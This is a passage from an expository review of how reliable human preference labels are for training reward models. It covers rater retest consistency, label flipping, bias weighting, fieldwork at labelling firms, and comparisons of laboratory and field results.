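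Raters were less consistent when the two copies were further apart in the queue. In the largest collection, copies that received different labels were an average of 213 documents apart, compared with 131 for copies that received the same label. The difference was in the same direction in all five collections and was statistically significant in three. Raters may remember a recent document and repeat their label, or their standards may change over time. In either case, a test that repeats items too soon will make raters look more consistent than they are.

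*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of whether people like answers that draw on what a chatbot remembers about them, includes a small test of repeated judgments. Ten participants judged 75 pairs of answers to their own questions again after three days. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The rate was 74% where they had first called one answer much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. That difference is in the expected direction, but with so few repeats it could be due to chance.

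A retest rate of 68% doesn't mean that 32% of the labels are wrong. If a rater picks answer A with probability $p$ each time, independently of the last time, the two choices agree with probability

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

This equals 68% when $p$ is 0.8, so a single label would match the rater's usual choice four times out of five. For the slight preferences, the figure would be about 71%. (The study also let people call two answers about the same, so some of the changes may be from a preference to a tie.)

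Stability depends on the task as well. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), raters scored how similar two answers were, then rescored some pairs after a long delay with the order reversed. No score moved by more than one point on a five-point scale. Judging similarity may be easier than judging quality. This test is also more lenient than checking whether a preference stays the same, since a one-point change in the scores of two close answers can reverse their ranking.

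Unstable individual labels can still produce a stable average. *LLMAdBench* (2026) collected preferences about how advertisements appear in chatbot answers, split them at random into halves many times, and compared the halves. The reliability was 0.966 for answers without an advertising label and 0.975 for answers with one. High reliability doesn't rule out a bias that all raters share, because that bias would appear in both halves.

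A company could measure its own retest rate cheaply. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between the first showing and the repeat, and estimate that this would add 5–10% to the labelling budget. The TREC results suggest that a gap of 20 items may be too short.

### Scores, choices and other people's labels

According to Wu, the paper that introduced Anthropic's preference dataset reports 63% agreement between the company's researchers and its raters. Wu's own participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Unlike Anthropic's raters, they were judging answers to a stranger's messages, so they may have looked for different things. Disagreement between people also includes differences in taste, which retesting one person excludes.

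Wu takes the 63% to imply that 10–15% of the labels are noise, which looks too low. If every pair had a correct answer, and researchers and raters made independent mistakes equally often, the formula above would give each group an error rate of about 25%. If the researchers made fewer mistakes than that, the raters' error rate would be higher.

The form of the question can change the label too. Psychologists have known since the 1970s that people sometimes choose one option over another but give the other a higher score. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, looked for this in 720 pairs from Anthropic's dataset. Their 33 raters, all computer science graduate students, scored each answer separately from 1 to 5. At a different time, they chose between the two answers or said they had no preference. The researchers then worked out which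 answer each rater had scored higher.

| Who or what is compared | Same label | Same label, or a tie on either side |
|---|---|---|
| One rater's scores and the same rater's choices | 60% | 88% |
| Two raters, both choosing | 59% | 81% |
| Two raters, both scoring | 54% | 86% |

By the strict count, raters agreed with themselves across the two formats about as often as they agreed with another rater within one format. However, most mismatches involved a tie, and outright reversals made up only 12%. The raters didn't repeat either format, so some of these reversals would probably have happened without a change of format.

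Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that choices are more reliable than scores, although developers often assume they are. Only about a quarter of the items that caused strong disagreement in one format did so in the other, so a developer who discards disputed items will discard different ones depending on whether it asks for choices or scores.

The study also shows a way to check for position bias without swapping the answers, which is to compare raters' preferences with the scores the answers received when shown alone. Raters preferred the first answer in 43% of cases and the second in 37%. Dsouza and Kovatchev attribute this gap to quality, because the first answers had also scored higher when shown alone.

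Two raters per pair are too few to tell whether people disagree about an item or are just confused by it. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) has better data for this. It includes both scores and choices for open-ended questions, with 25 choices for each of 500 pairs.

### The same request in different words

Ghafouri and colleagues checked whether individual raters scored similar items consistently in two research datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot answers during conversations, and in PluriHarms, they score how harmful a prompt is. The researchers used a language model to find pairs of similar items scored by the same person, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more on the roughly 100-point scales. By this measure, 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

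Neither figure is a stable estimate. The PRISM rate rose to about 55% when the researchers checked it on a wider pool of similar pairs. The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers say that in four of those pairs one prompt is more harmful than the other, so raters should score them differently.

The researchers also examined 44 cases in PRISM where one person gave the same answer scores at least 15 points apart, and classed 25 as non-attitudes. One rater, for instance, scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. This person seems to have had no real opinion about greetings, but PRISM's raters score answers within a conversation, so the reply may also have fitted some conversations better than others. The 44 cases can't show how common such changes are, because the researchers picked them for being inconsistent.

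The best evidence on wording comes from the three PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent:

| Topic of the two prompts | Average harm score for each wording | Raters whose scores differed by over 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22% |
| Overriding a reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24% |

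In the last two pairs, about as many raters changed their score a lot for the app as for the reactor. For the app, the changes went in both directions and nearly cancelled out, so an average over many raters would hardly depend on the wording. For the reactor, the second wording lowered the average by 15 points, and adding raters wouldn't remove that shift. The shift is a bias if the two requests are equally harmful. One researcher judged that they are, although the first prompt asks for a rapid increase in the reaction and the second asks for maximum power. A production dataset would usually contain only one of the two wordings, so the shift wouldn't be visible.

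Ghafouri and colleagues followed this up with a survey of 15 people, who scored both wordings of two prompt pairs. The average score moved by 17.7 points between wordings, though the shift was statistically significant for only one pair. Only two people (about 13%) changed a score by 15 points or more, which is hard to reconcile with the size of the average shifts. The reported spread implies an average shift of about 26 points for one of the pairs. That would require both people to cross almost the whole scale and nearly everyone else to move by just under 15 points. The survey is also too small to add much evidence.

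### Who a consistency filter removes

As the first section mentioned, 18.6% of majority harm verdicts flipped when Ghafouri and colleagues dropped inconsistent raters. Their filter, which they applied to PluriHarms, doesn't use repeated questions, or even the similar pairs above. They grouped the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated for each rater and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the rater's scores}}$$

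A ratio near 1 means that the rater's scores vary as much within a theme as across random prompts. The rater may be answering carelessly, or may be paying attention to differences within the theme. Two of the PluriHarms prompts ask which objects people use to injure themselves, and one of them adds that the writer wants to avoid the risks. In their wording analysis, the researchers expect raters to score that prompt as less harmful. A rater who does so looks less consistent under the filter than one who gives both prompts the same high score.

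This could explain why the raters with low ratios gave harsher scores. Someone who treats every prompt about self-harm as dangerous will have a lower ratio and a higher average score than someone who makes allowances for context. The filter would then remove milder views along with careless answers.

Some of the flips may also be due to chance. Each result is the majority vote of five raters drawn at a time, so a prompt that divides raters almost evenly can flip depending on which raters are drawn. Compared with draws from all raters, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent half voted, but 11 also flipped when only the less consistent half did.

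A company would have to show raters the same items twice to separate careless raters from lenient ones. A rater who gives the same lenient score both times is consistent, even if other raters disagree with the score.

### What reward models learn from flipped labels

Unstable labels matter to the extent that they change the reward model trained on them. Wu flipped a random share of the 160,800 preference labels in Anthropic's training set and trained two kinds of reward model on the result, DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion parameters). The average score gap between preferred and rejected answers fell by half when 16.3% of the labels were flipped for DeBERTa and when 32.6% were flipped for Gemma 2.

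A drop of this kind is what the Bradley-Terry model predicts. If A should win with probability $p$ and a share $s$ of the labels is flipped at random, A wins in the data with probability

$$p' = (1-s)\,p + s\,(1-p)$$

With a quarter of the labels flipped, a 73% chance of preferring A falls to 62%, and the score gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.47. A stays ahead until half of the labels are flipped. Random flips lower $\beta$ without adding a bias, and a developer could undo the shrinkage by multiplying all the scores.

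The loss of correct order is more serious, and it came more slowly. The table shows the results for DeBERTa:

| Labels flipped | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in accuracy on test pairs, in percentage points | 0.9 | 4.5 | 17.4 |
| Test pairs where it disagreed with the model trained on unflipped labels | 11% | 20% | 44% |

Wu rightly points out that a developer who watched only accuracy would overlook a 10% corruption, but the corruption would have reduced accuracy only slightly. Two models trained on the same unflipped labels would also disagree on some pairs, so the flips don't account for all of the 11% disagreement.

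Wu also had the corrupted models pick the best of up to 64 answers and scored their picks with the model trained on unflipped labels. When half of the labels were flipped, the picks were no better than random, as expected from labels that contain no information. The scores that the corrupted models gave their own picks still rose with the number of answers, but random scores would too, because the highest of 64 draws is usually higher than the highest of four.

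Random errors strengthened the correlation between an answer's length and its reward, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% of them flipped. Even the models trained with half the labels flipped tended to rank longer answers higher. The flips didn't favour length, so this link must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from the models' earlier training on text. This may help explain why Bharadwaj's reward models scored long answers higher when the raters didn't prefer them. Careless labelling could then make a reward model more biased even if no rater is biased.

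It also mattered which labels were wrong. When Wu flipped the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps, the signal nearly disappeared, and DeBERTa disagreed with the uncorrupted model on 40% of test pairs. Flipping the 30% with the largest gaps left the signal mostly intact, with disagreement on 23%. Wu argues that real instability is concentrated on pairs with small gaps, because the language models accepted a wrong choice more readily when their first choice had been "weak". But "weak" only means that the model had disagreed with the human label. The three-day retest provides more direct evidence, but only a small amount.

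The experiment with close calls is still a worst case, because Wu reversed all of them. A rater who is unsure picks the less favoured answer only some of the time, which would be about 29% at the retest rate for slight preferences. That weakens what the model learns from those pairs but doesn't reverse it.

A retest rate is also not directly comparable with the 16.3% or 32.6%, because those flips were added to whatever errors Anthropic's labels already contained, while another company's production labels already include their own instability. The two reward models are small by current standards. Wu puts production reward models at 7 to over 70 billion parameters and suggests that they may tolerate more errors, although two models of different designs are too few to establish a trend.

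### Giving doubtful labels less weight

If a developer knew which labels were unreliable, the reward model could learn less from them. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, propose doing this through $\beta$, often called the rationality parameter. Developers normally use one fixed value for all labels. Horter and colleagues instead give each label its own:

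$$\beta_i = \sigma\big(k(\theta - D_i)\big)$$

Here $D_i$ is a language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias led to the choice, $\theta$ is the value of $D_i$ at which a label starts to lose most of its weight, and $k$ sets how sharply the weight falls. The weight $\beta$ is near 1 for labels that look sound and near 0 for labels that look biased, so the biased-looking labels have almost no effect on the reward model.

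The researchers tested this on psychology questions with known correct answers, such as the Linda problem, in which many people think a woman is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller. They used no human raters and simulated the labels so that the biased answer won three times out of four. On the larger of two question sets, the model answered 42.4% of test questions correctly before training, 1.8% after training with a fixed $\beta$, and 67.6% after training with the varying $\beta$.

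The improvement depended almost entirely on whether the language model could recognise the bias. It was more than 80 percentage points for each of the 21 types of bias where the model's accuracy was above 85%, and at most 1 point for the four where accuracy was below 55%. The researchers needed 20 examples with known answers for each type of bias to correct cases where the detector's signal was reversed. They chose $k$ and $\theta$ by how well these values separated biased from correct choices.

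Biased labels probably make up a much smaller share in production than in the simulations, whose fixed mixes always had at least as many biased labels as correct ones. In such mixes, even a mediocre detector removes more bad labels than good ones. Suppose that a bias decides 5% of a company's labels, and that the detector flags 80% of these and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 labels, it would flag 40 biased ones and 190 sound ones. A detector that treats choosing the longer answer as a sign of bias will mostly flag cases where the longer answer won, including those where it was more complete. Removing these labels would do more harm than losing 190 sound labels at random, because the reward model would learn to prefer short answers even though the raters had no such preference.

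Changing $\beta$ also treats a bias as noise. This helps when some raters resist the bias, because their labels keep their weight and show which answer is better. If nearly all raters lean the same way on a question, reducing the weight of the biased labels leaves little to learn from. Estimating the pull $b$ directly would keep every label in use, but the developer would need to know the size and direction of $b$ in the production labels.

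## What field studies of raters and practitioners find

Researchers can learn little from experiments and stored labels about the instructions raters receive, how fast their employers require them to work, or who can overrule them. Some have therefore visited labelling firms, interviewed raters, or watched engineers judge the output of language models. They found working conditions that could make bias rates in production differ from those in experiments, but they didn't measure the rates themselves.

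### Inside labelling firms

Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, describe several weeks of fieldwork at two firms that label images for clients. The firm in Buenos Aires employed around 200 people, mainly young and from very poor neighbourhoods, and paid its raters $1.70 an hour, then the legal minimum. The firm in Sofia used about 60 freelancers, who were refugees and migrants from the Middle East, and paid them by the picture or the label. The researchers also drew on 24 interviews, including some with managers at larger labelling firms and staff at a Berlin company that uses labelled images.

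In one project in Sofia, raters labelled faces for a facial recognition model. The client instructed them by email to record each person's sex, an age group and one of seven ethnicities, such as Korean or Latino. The raters found this easy, though the researchers had expected them to struggle, and the project manager recalled no questions. The firm's founder said that if the team was unsure about a label, it would ask the client and do as the client said.

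The Buenos Aires firm had a similar chain, in which a question went from the rater to a reviewer, a team leader, a quality analyst and finally the client. One reviewer recalled being certain of her interpretation on a project until the client rejected the work, and she concluded that she had been wrong all along. In another project, a potential client let the team invent its own categories for vehicles entering a petrol station. The team found this uncomfortable, and its quality analyst said they tried to guess what the client would value most. At both firms, people defined quality as doing what the client expects.

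Agreement between raters in such a firm partly measures how well the firm has taught them the client's interpretation. This agreement is useful if the labels are supposed to express the client's view, as in Coyne's extension model, but it is poor evidence that the interpretation is correct or that the public would share it.

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, interviewed 25 raters in India, 10 managers of labelling work and 12 engineers who used the labels. Most of the raters labelled images and video for the car industry. They had fixed salaries, but their contracts lasted only 12 to 18 months on average, and they worried about their jobs and their performance. They described enormous pressure from unrealistic deadlines. As soon as they could complete the day's tasks, the firm raised the target.

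Rising targets make it less likely that production raters have more time to check facts than Hosking's raters did. But neither Wang nor Miceli compared labels made under tight and relaxed deadlines, so their studies can't show how much haste changes the labels.

Both studies describe several layers of checking. So does *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnography of two centres in India where senior raters checked the work of entry-level ones. Some projects involved hundreds of raters and over 50,000 labels a day. Extra checks catch some mistakes, but a reviewer who accepts or corrects a colleague's label is much like a rater checking an AI's suggestion. The first label could anchor the reviewer, and the dataset would then record one person's mistake as a label two people had approved. A firm could measure this by giving its reviewers some deliberately wrong labels and hiding the first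 label on other items.

There is less evidence on raters who work outside their expertise. At a firm in Sofia, a colleague translated some briefings into Arabic, and an intern thought the firm lacked the vocabulary to explain sensitive categories such as race and gender to its raters. A misunderstanding from a briefing can affect everyone who attended, so a majority vote wouldn't remove the resulting errors.

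The raters in Miceli's and Wang's studies mostly outlined objects in images or sorted images into categories, and their work predates ChatGPT. Comparing two chatbot answers takes more judgement than outlining a dented car door, so the instructions may determine fewer of the labels, and raters may spend more effort guessing what the client wants.

### Employers' power and raters' psychology

Miceli and colleagues argue that research on biased labels has focused too much on the raters. They believe that client and market demands fundamentally affect the data, because firms impose categories on raters, who come to see them as obvious. Wang and colleagues likewise conclude that the priorities of people above the raters dictate the raters' work.

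One could extend this argument to say that raters' psychology hardly matters. If a company can tell raters what to see, correct those who disagree and stop hiring those who keep disagreeing, few of their own leanings should reach the dataset. The face project supports part of this. Its most questionable feature was the list of seven ethnicities, which even an unbiased rater would have had to choose from.

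Instructions can also create something that looks like a cognitive bias. If a company's guidelines reward thorough answers, its raters will often choose the longer of two answers. A researcher who has the labels but not the guidelines might call this a length bias, although the raters were doing what the company asked.

But interviews and observation are poor tools for finding the biases in the earlier sections. A rater who is stricter at 3 a.m. probably doesn't know it, so can't tell an interviewer. Miceli and colleagues also say they chose firms with traditional management partly because they expected hierarchies to be easier to trace there. Such firms are good for studying how power works, but they are a poor sample for comparing its influence with that of cognitive bias. Their own claim is more modest than the extreme version, since they call power relations "as problematic as" individual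 subjectivity.

Bing's raters are evidence against the extreme view that cognitive biases appear only in experiments. Their scores varied with the hour of the day, even though they had passed a test, followed long guidelines and faced audits, and no manager had told them to be stricter at night.

In the choice formula, instructions mainly change $r$, the quality that raters are supposed to see, while a cognitive bias adds $b$, the pull of an irrelevant feature. Both can affect the same label. To test the effect of instructions, a company could give two groups of raters different guidelines for the same answers. To test for position bias, it could keep the guidelines the same and swap the order of the answers. Varying both guidelines and order in one experiment would show whether the effect of one depends on the other.

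Strict guidelines probably lower the rate of biased labels, because the same bias changes fewer choices when the instructions nearly determine the answer. A company with such guidelines could therefore have a low rate even if its raters were as prone to the bias as people in an experiment. The bias would still affect labels on items the guidelines don't cover.

### Criteria that change during the work

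Engineers who evaluate their own models often have no client to tell them what a good answer is. Shankar and Zamfirescu-Pereira (2024) built EvalGen, a tool that helps people write automatic checks for a language model's output, and describe a problem they call criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?*. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading outputs helps them work out what their criteria are. Some criteria even seem to depend on the particular outputs a person has seen.

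Criteria drift can improve labels. Someone who sees a model invent a reference for the first time may start checking references, which will make their later labels better. An experimenter could mistake this drift for anchoring or threshold priming, because in all three cases earlier items affect later labels.

A company could separate learning from priming by showing the same outputs to different people in different orders, then having everyone grade the first few again at the end. If people are learning, those who began with different outputs should end up with similar standards. Under priming, their standards would keep following whatever they had seen recently. (Some people may also learn different lessons from the same outputs, so a failure to converge wouldn't prove priming.)

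Either way, raters may apply different standards to the first and last labels in a project. If a team grades its old model first and its new one last, the comparison includes the change in standards. Raters who apply a better standard later can fail gold questions written at the start, and the change would also appear as inconsistency in a retest. Lambert's expectation that developers will discard more of the early batches therefore makes sense, even if raters were careful from the first day.

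In *Aligning Human and LLM Judgments*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) asked 15 employees of one company, all with experience of evaluating models, to write criteria for an AI judge. Participants judged article summaries, answers to staff questions about company policy, and invitations to an office party. They did each task once with direct scoring, where the AI judge assesses each answer separately, and once with pairwise comparison. Because this was a controlled study with set tasks, it doesn't show how participants behave in their ordinary work.

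Seven participants preferred direct scoring, four preferred pairwise comparison, and the other four wanted both or said it depended on the task. People who preferred direct scoring felt it gave them more control. One pointed out that a ranking still has a winner when every answer is bad. Those who preferred comparisons found it easier to write criteria for them, especially when quality was hard to define. These preferences don't show which method produces better labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev found no evidence that raters' choices are more reliable than their scores.

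For the party invitations, participants wrote criteria for how inclusive each email was. Some wanted the email to mention every culture's holidays, while others wanted it to mention none. One took "inclusive" to be about money and required gifts to cost no more than $40. Two careful people could therefore give the same email opposite labels without either being biased. If a company changed the wording of its guidelines, labels could shift by more than many of the bias rates measured in experiments.

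Participants also revised their own judgements after seeing the AI's. One said that the AI had been more accurate than they were on their own criterion and had exposed gaps in a quick assessment. The revision may have corrected a real oversight, but when people revise their judgements this way, their final agreement with an AI judge is not independent evidence that the judge works. The same problem arose when Schroeder's raters adopted GPT-4's suggestions. The AI judges in Ashktorab's study showed position bias in 35% of evaluations, but this figure does not measure position bias in the participants.

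### Why half of developers' actions counted as biased

In *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched seven students and seven professional developers use language models on their own projects. Each participant worked for an hour on a video call while thinking aloud, then answered questions about what they had done. Software developers aren't raters, but much of their work with these tools is deciding whether to accept a model's output.

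The researchers divided the recordings into 2,013 actions, each a step towards a single goal, such as writing a prompt, editing code or pasting in a suggestion. They started with a list of 239 biases, kept 90 that seemed relevant to work with language models, and sorted these into 15 categories with a psychologist's help. Two researchers then examined what each developer did and said, and discussed the categories until they agreed. They also recorded whether the developer later undid, redid or discarded the action.

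| | Actions | Coded as biased | Later reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a language model | 808 | 56.4% | 29.5% |
| Not involving one | 1,205 | 43.7% | 22.2% |
| All | 2,013 | 48.8% | 25.1% |

(The paper's abstract says that interactions with language models made up 56.4% of the biased actions. Its own counts put that share at 46%. The 56.4% is the share of those interactions that the researchers coded as biased.)

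One developer pasted styling code from ChatGPT while saying he wasn't sure it would work, and it broke his page. The researchers coded this as instant gratification, the most common category in work with language models. Another developer got a wrong answer from ChatGPT and then dismissed a later, correct one as another wrong answer, which they coded as belief confirmation. Thanking the model could count as humanisation, but this category was rare.

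The 48.8% is the share of actions that observers considered biased, not a bias rate, because the study had no comparison condition. The researchers could, for example, have shown developers the same code under an AI's name and a colleague's name. Without such a comparison, nobody knows how many developers would have pasted in the code anyway. Pasting code in to see what happens can also be sensible when an error is easy to undo.

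The gap of almost 13 points between actions with and without a language model looks more like a bias rate, but developers chose when to use the model and may have turned to it for harder or less familiar work. The statistical test also treats the 2,013 actions as independent, although they came from only 14 people and one mistaken assumption could lead to a series of biased actions. The researchers could also see how each action turned out, which may have made failures look more biased to them than successes.

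Among actions involving a language model, developers reversed 29.8% of the biased ones and, according to the study's counts, about 29.0% of the rest. One would expect a larger gap if the coded biases were harmful. Fixation was an exception, with 43.4% reversed. An earlier study of programmers without language models had coded 45.7% of actions as biased, close to the 47.1% Zhou and colleagues got when they applied its categories to their own recordings. But programmers in the earlier study reversed about 80% of their biased actions, compared with 27% in the new one. Reversals within an hour miss bugs that appear later, so the low figure doesn't show that the actions were harmless.

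Zhou and colleagues also surveyed 22 other developers. More than half said developers often or always experience two kinds of bias that the researchers never saw in the sessions: a preference for default options and a belief in hidden patterns. Either the sessions were too short for these biases to appear, or developers are poor judges of which biases affect them. A company that asked its raters which biases to test for would face the same uncertainty.

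### What screening and training leave behind

Companies might avoid some of these problems by choosing raters who think more carefully. *K-HATERS* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2023) tested this idea with the cognitive reflection test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. In the best-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. The ball costs 5 cents, but many people say 10.

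The researchers gave six such puzzles to 405 raters who labelled about 192,000 Korean news comments for offensiveness. They trained one hate-speech classifier on the labels from raters who had solved none of the puzzles, and another on an equally large random sample of everyone else's labels. The first classifier was less accurate, and its error rates differed more between comments about different groups, such as women or followers of a religion.

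These raters had already completed a training session and a pilot round and received individual feedback. If the comparison is sound, differences in label quality remained after training, and a short puzzle test could detect them. But the labels used to test the classifiers came from the same workforce, mostly from raters who had solved at least one puzzle. The classifier trained on labels from raters who had solved none may have done worse partly because it learned a minority's standards. The other classifier probably also learned from many more people, so one person's odd habits would have affected it less.

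The study also didn't vary irrelevant features such as length, position or a suggested label, so it can't show that people who solve the puzzles are less susceptible to them. Park and colleagues cite research that links low scores to reliance on mental shortcuts, but a score of zero could also mean that a rater rushed through the test. They warn against using the test to reject applicants, because that could discriminate against some groups, and suggest using it in pilot rounds to find raters who are inattentive or have misunderstood the guidelines.

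Other controls have an equally mixed record. Bing's experienced raters showed much less left-side bias than novices, but the two groups judged different pages. On DiagnosUs, making blasts rare among the gold questions caused raters to miss more blasts. Clients may also be unwilling to pay for audits. In the petrol-station project, the team leader simplified the task and saved time by having each rater count a single type of vehicle. The quality analyst asked how the team could check the counts with so few reviewers, and said that the client wouldn't pay for cross-checking.

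### Checking a rater when no answer is right

Audits are harder still for preference labels, because two careful people can prefer different answers. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of monitoring raters, checking their labels against an expert's or against their own repeat labels. In its model, a rater treats an item carefully with probability $\eta$ and otherwise picks either answer with equal probability. A careful rater prefers answer A with probability $p$, the share of the population that prefers it.

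If the expert is simply another careful person from that population, the chance that the rater and the expert agree is

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta}{2}(2p-1)^2$$

Suppose 70% of people prefer A. A rater who is always careful agrees with the expert 58% of the time, and one who always flips a coin, 50% of the time. To tell them apart with at most a 5% chance of misjudging either, a company would need to check about 420 such items per rater.

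Asking a rater to judge the same items twice can reveal more. A careful rater with firm views would repeat every choice, while someone choosing at random would repeat about half. Real raters are less consistent, but even at the 68% repeat rate found in the small three-day retest, the same calculation shows that about 80 repeated items would be enough, instead of 420.

Consistency checks can't detect most biases, however. In the model, bad labels are coin flips, with a low $\beta$ and no pull $b$. But a rater who always picks the longer answer will pass every check. If the company pays a bonus for consistency, raters have a reason to adopt such a rule, since it is quick to apply and easy to repeat. Swapping the answers before showing them again would catch only raters who favour one side of the screen.

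Liu and colleagues also analyse how to pay raters when a company can only estimate the quality of their work. The company does worse than it would if it could observe quality perfectly. If pay rises steadily with measured quality, this shortfall shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of checks. If raters instead get a single bonus for passing a threshold, it shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$. Going from 100 checks to 10,000 would cut the shortfall by a factor of about 100 with steadily rising pay and about 14 with the single bonus. The analysis assumes that raters can improve their labels by trying harder and will do so for money. Beck's bonus made no measurable difference, but the bonus was small. If the checks miss a bias, even the best contract gives raters no reason to avoid it.

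### Raters under strain

In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that prolonged stress or distressing material could also change which answers raters prefer. For instance, a rater who has spent weeks reading about violence might come to favour answers that offer strong emotional reassurance before any advice. The paper contains definitions, a model, five predictions and a plan for a pilot study, but no data.

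They extend the Bradley-Terry model by letting an answer's score depend on the rater's state $s$:

$$P_s(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\big(r(A \mid s) - r(B \mid s)\big)$$

The reward model then learns from the average of these probabilities across all the raters' states. Suppose, using invented numbers, that raters choose the more reassuring answer 45% of the time in their usual state and 65% of the time under strain. If strained raters supply 10% of the labels, raters choose that answer in 47% of comparisons overall. If they supply more than a quarter, raters choose it more than half the time, and the reward model learns to prefer it. Collecting more labels under the same conditions wouldn't correct this, and checking whether raters agree wouldn't either if the same conditions affect all of them.

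The proposal depends on whether strain has such an effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge that most public evidence of psychological strain comes from safety labelling and content moderation, with less about people who compare chatbot answers. They suggest that strain could still affect preference labels if raters move between the two kinds of work, or if the conversations they compare are themselves distressing. Evidence that raters suffer would not show that their preferences change, or in which direction. Exhausted raters might become indifferent and choose at random, or find emotional answers irritating.

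The closest evidence from a system in real use is the drop in Bing's quality score during a religious festival. The drop suggests that a condition affecting many raters can shift many labels at once, but its cause is unconfirmed, and the raters were labeling search results.

The pilot study would examine the style of publicly available models. It could find that some models offer unusually strong reassurance, but this might be because users like that style, company guidelines ask for it, or the example answers used in training contain it. The study couldn't establish how any particular model was trained. A more direct test would need a labelling firm's cooperation. The firm could have raters compare the same pairs of answers before and after a period of safety labelling, while a second group did neutral work between the two comparisons. If the first group's preferences shifted more, the difference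 between the groups would be a bias rate. The firm could then check how many of its production labels come from raters who have recently done safety labelling.

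## What other professions show when laboratory biases are looked for at work

Researchers have not measured most rater biases in production labels, so the next best guide is other professions where they have compared laboratory results with practice. One such comparison found that radiologists missed more cancers in the clinic than in the laboratory. Psychologists and economists have made many such comparisons, though none of those below involves labels for AI.

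### 217 pairs of laboratory and field effects

*Revisiting Truth or Triviality* (Mitchell, 2012) is one of the broadest comparisons of laboratory and field results in psychology. Mitchell searched more than 1,100 papers for meta-analyses, which combine many studies of one topic, that gave separate averages for laboratory and field research. He found 82, which supplied 217 pairs of averages on topics from aggression to personnel selection. Some pairs instead compared less and more realistic conditions, such as imagined and real offences in research on forgiveness. Mitchell converted every effect to a correlation $r$, which ranges from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no effect.

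Across the pairs, laboratory and field effects had a correlation of 0.71, or 0.64 if one extreme pair is included. This was close to the 0.73 that Anderson, Lindsay and Bushman (1999), in *Research in the Psychological Laboratory*, had found with 38 pairs. But the subfields differed a great deal:

| Subfield | Pairs | Correlation between laboratory and field | Effects that changed direction |
|---|---|---|---|
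| Industrial and organisational psychology | 72 | 0.89 | 2 of 71 |
| Personality psychology | 22 | 0.83 | 1 of 22 |
| Social psychology | 80 | 0.53 | 21 of 80 |
| All subfields | 216 | 0.71 | 30 of 215 |

Without industrial and organisational psychology, which studies people at work, the overall correlation falls to 0.55.

Small laboratory effects changed direction in the field 23% of the time, medium ones 6% and large ones 3%. Chance probably explains some of this, because an effect close to zero can be positive in one set of studies and negative in the next. A reversal therefore doesn't always mean that people behave in the opposite way at work. The pattern still matters for labelling, because many of the biases measured there are small.

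The topic closest to labelling in Mitchell's data is personnel evaluation and job performance, which includes research on how people judge others' work. Its correlation between laboratory and field results was 0.74, compared with 0.92 for the selection and training of staff and 0.97 for organisational behaviour. This gives less reason to expect labelling biases to carry over as well as other workplace findings.

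In the Association for Psychological Science's *Great Results in the Psych Lab*, Mitchell suggests a reason for the gap between subfields. Psychologists who study workplaces often try to recreate workplace conditions in the laboratory, whereas social psychologists try to produce the same thoughts or feelings with different materials. He didn't test this explanation. If it is right, an experiment that uses a company's own screens, guidelines and items should predict the company's labels better than one that uses something like Eickhoff's meaningless k-Index.

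### Why a high correlation doesn't preserve size

A correlation measures how closely pairs of values follow a straight line, however steep the line is, so it can be high even when biases are much smaller in production than in experiments. Suppose that four biases shift labels by 5, 10, 15 and 20 percentage points in experiments, and by 1, 2, 3 and 4 points in production. The correlation is 1, although each bias is only a fifth as large in production.

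Mitchell's effects, by contrast, averaged 0.17 in both the laboratory and the field. But the differences between paired laboratory and field effects had a standard deviation of 0.18, slightly more than the mean effect. A laboratory effect of 0.17 could therefore easily be absent in the field, or twice as large. The increases and decreases cancelled out in the average, so a company can't use it to correct for one particular bias.

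The pairs of lab and field results may also be unrepresentative, because the comparison could include only topics that researchers had studied in both settings. Coppock and Green (2014), in *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, reviewed social science experiments and found a rank correlation of 0.73 between lab and field results, but warned that the ad hoc way researchers put such pairs together may distort the figure. Most rater biases have no field estimate, so neither comparison could include them.

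Mitchell concludes that people should judge whether laboratory results hold outside the laboratory "finding by finding, setting by setting". Four well-known cases from economics show how much the answers can vary.

### Experienced dealers and professional traders

People often become reluctant to give up an object once they own it, which economists call the endowment effect. In one test, researchers give each participant one of two objects at random and offer to exchange it for the other. About half should accept if their preferences don't depend on which object they received, but far fewer usually do.

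In 2003, the economist John List reported an experiment with dealers in a real market. According to a summary in *Reconsidering the Effect of Market Experience on the “Endowment Effect”* (Engelmann and Hollard, 2010), the most experienced dealers did not show the endowment effect, which is a reluctance to part with things one owns. That doesn't by itself prove that experience removes the bias, since people who part with things easily may be more likely to stay in the trade.

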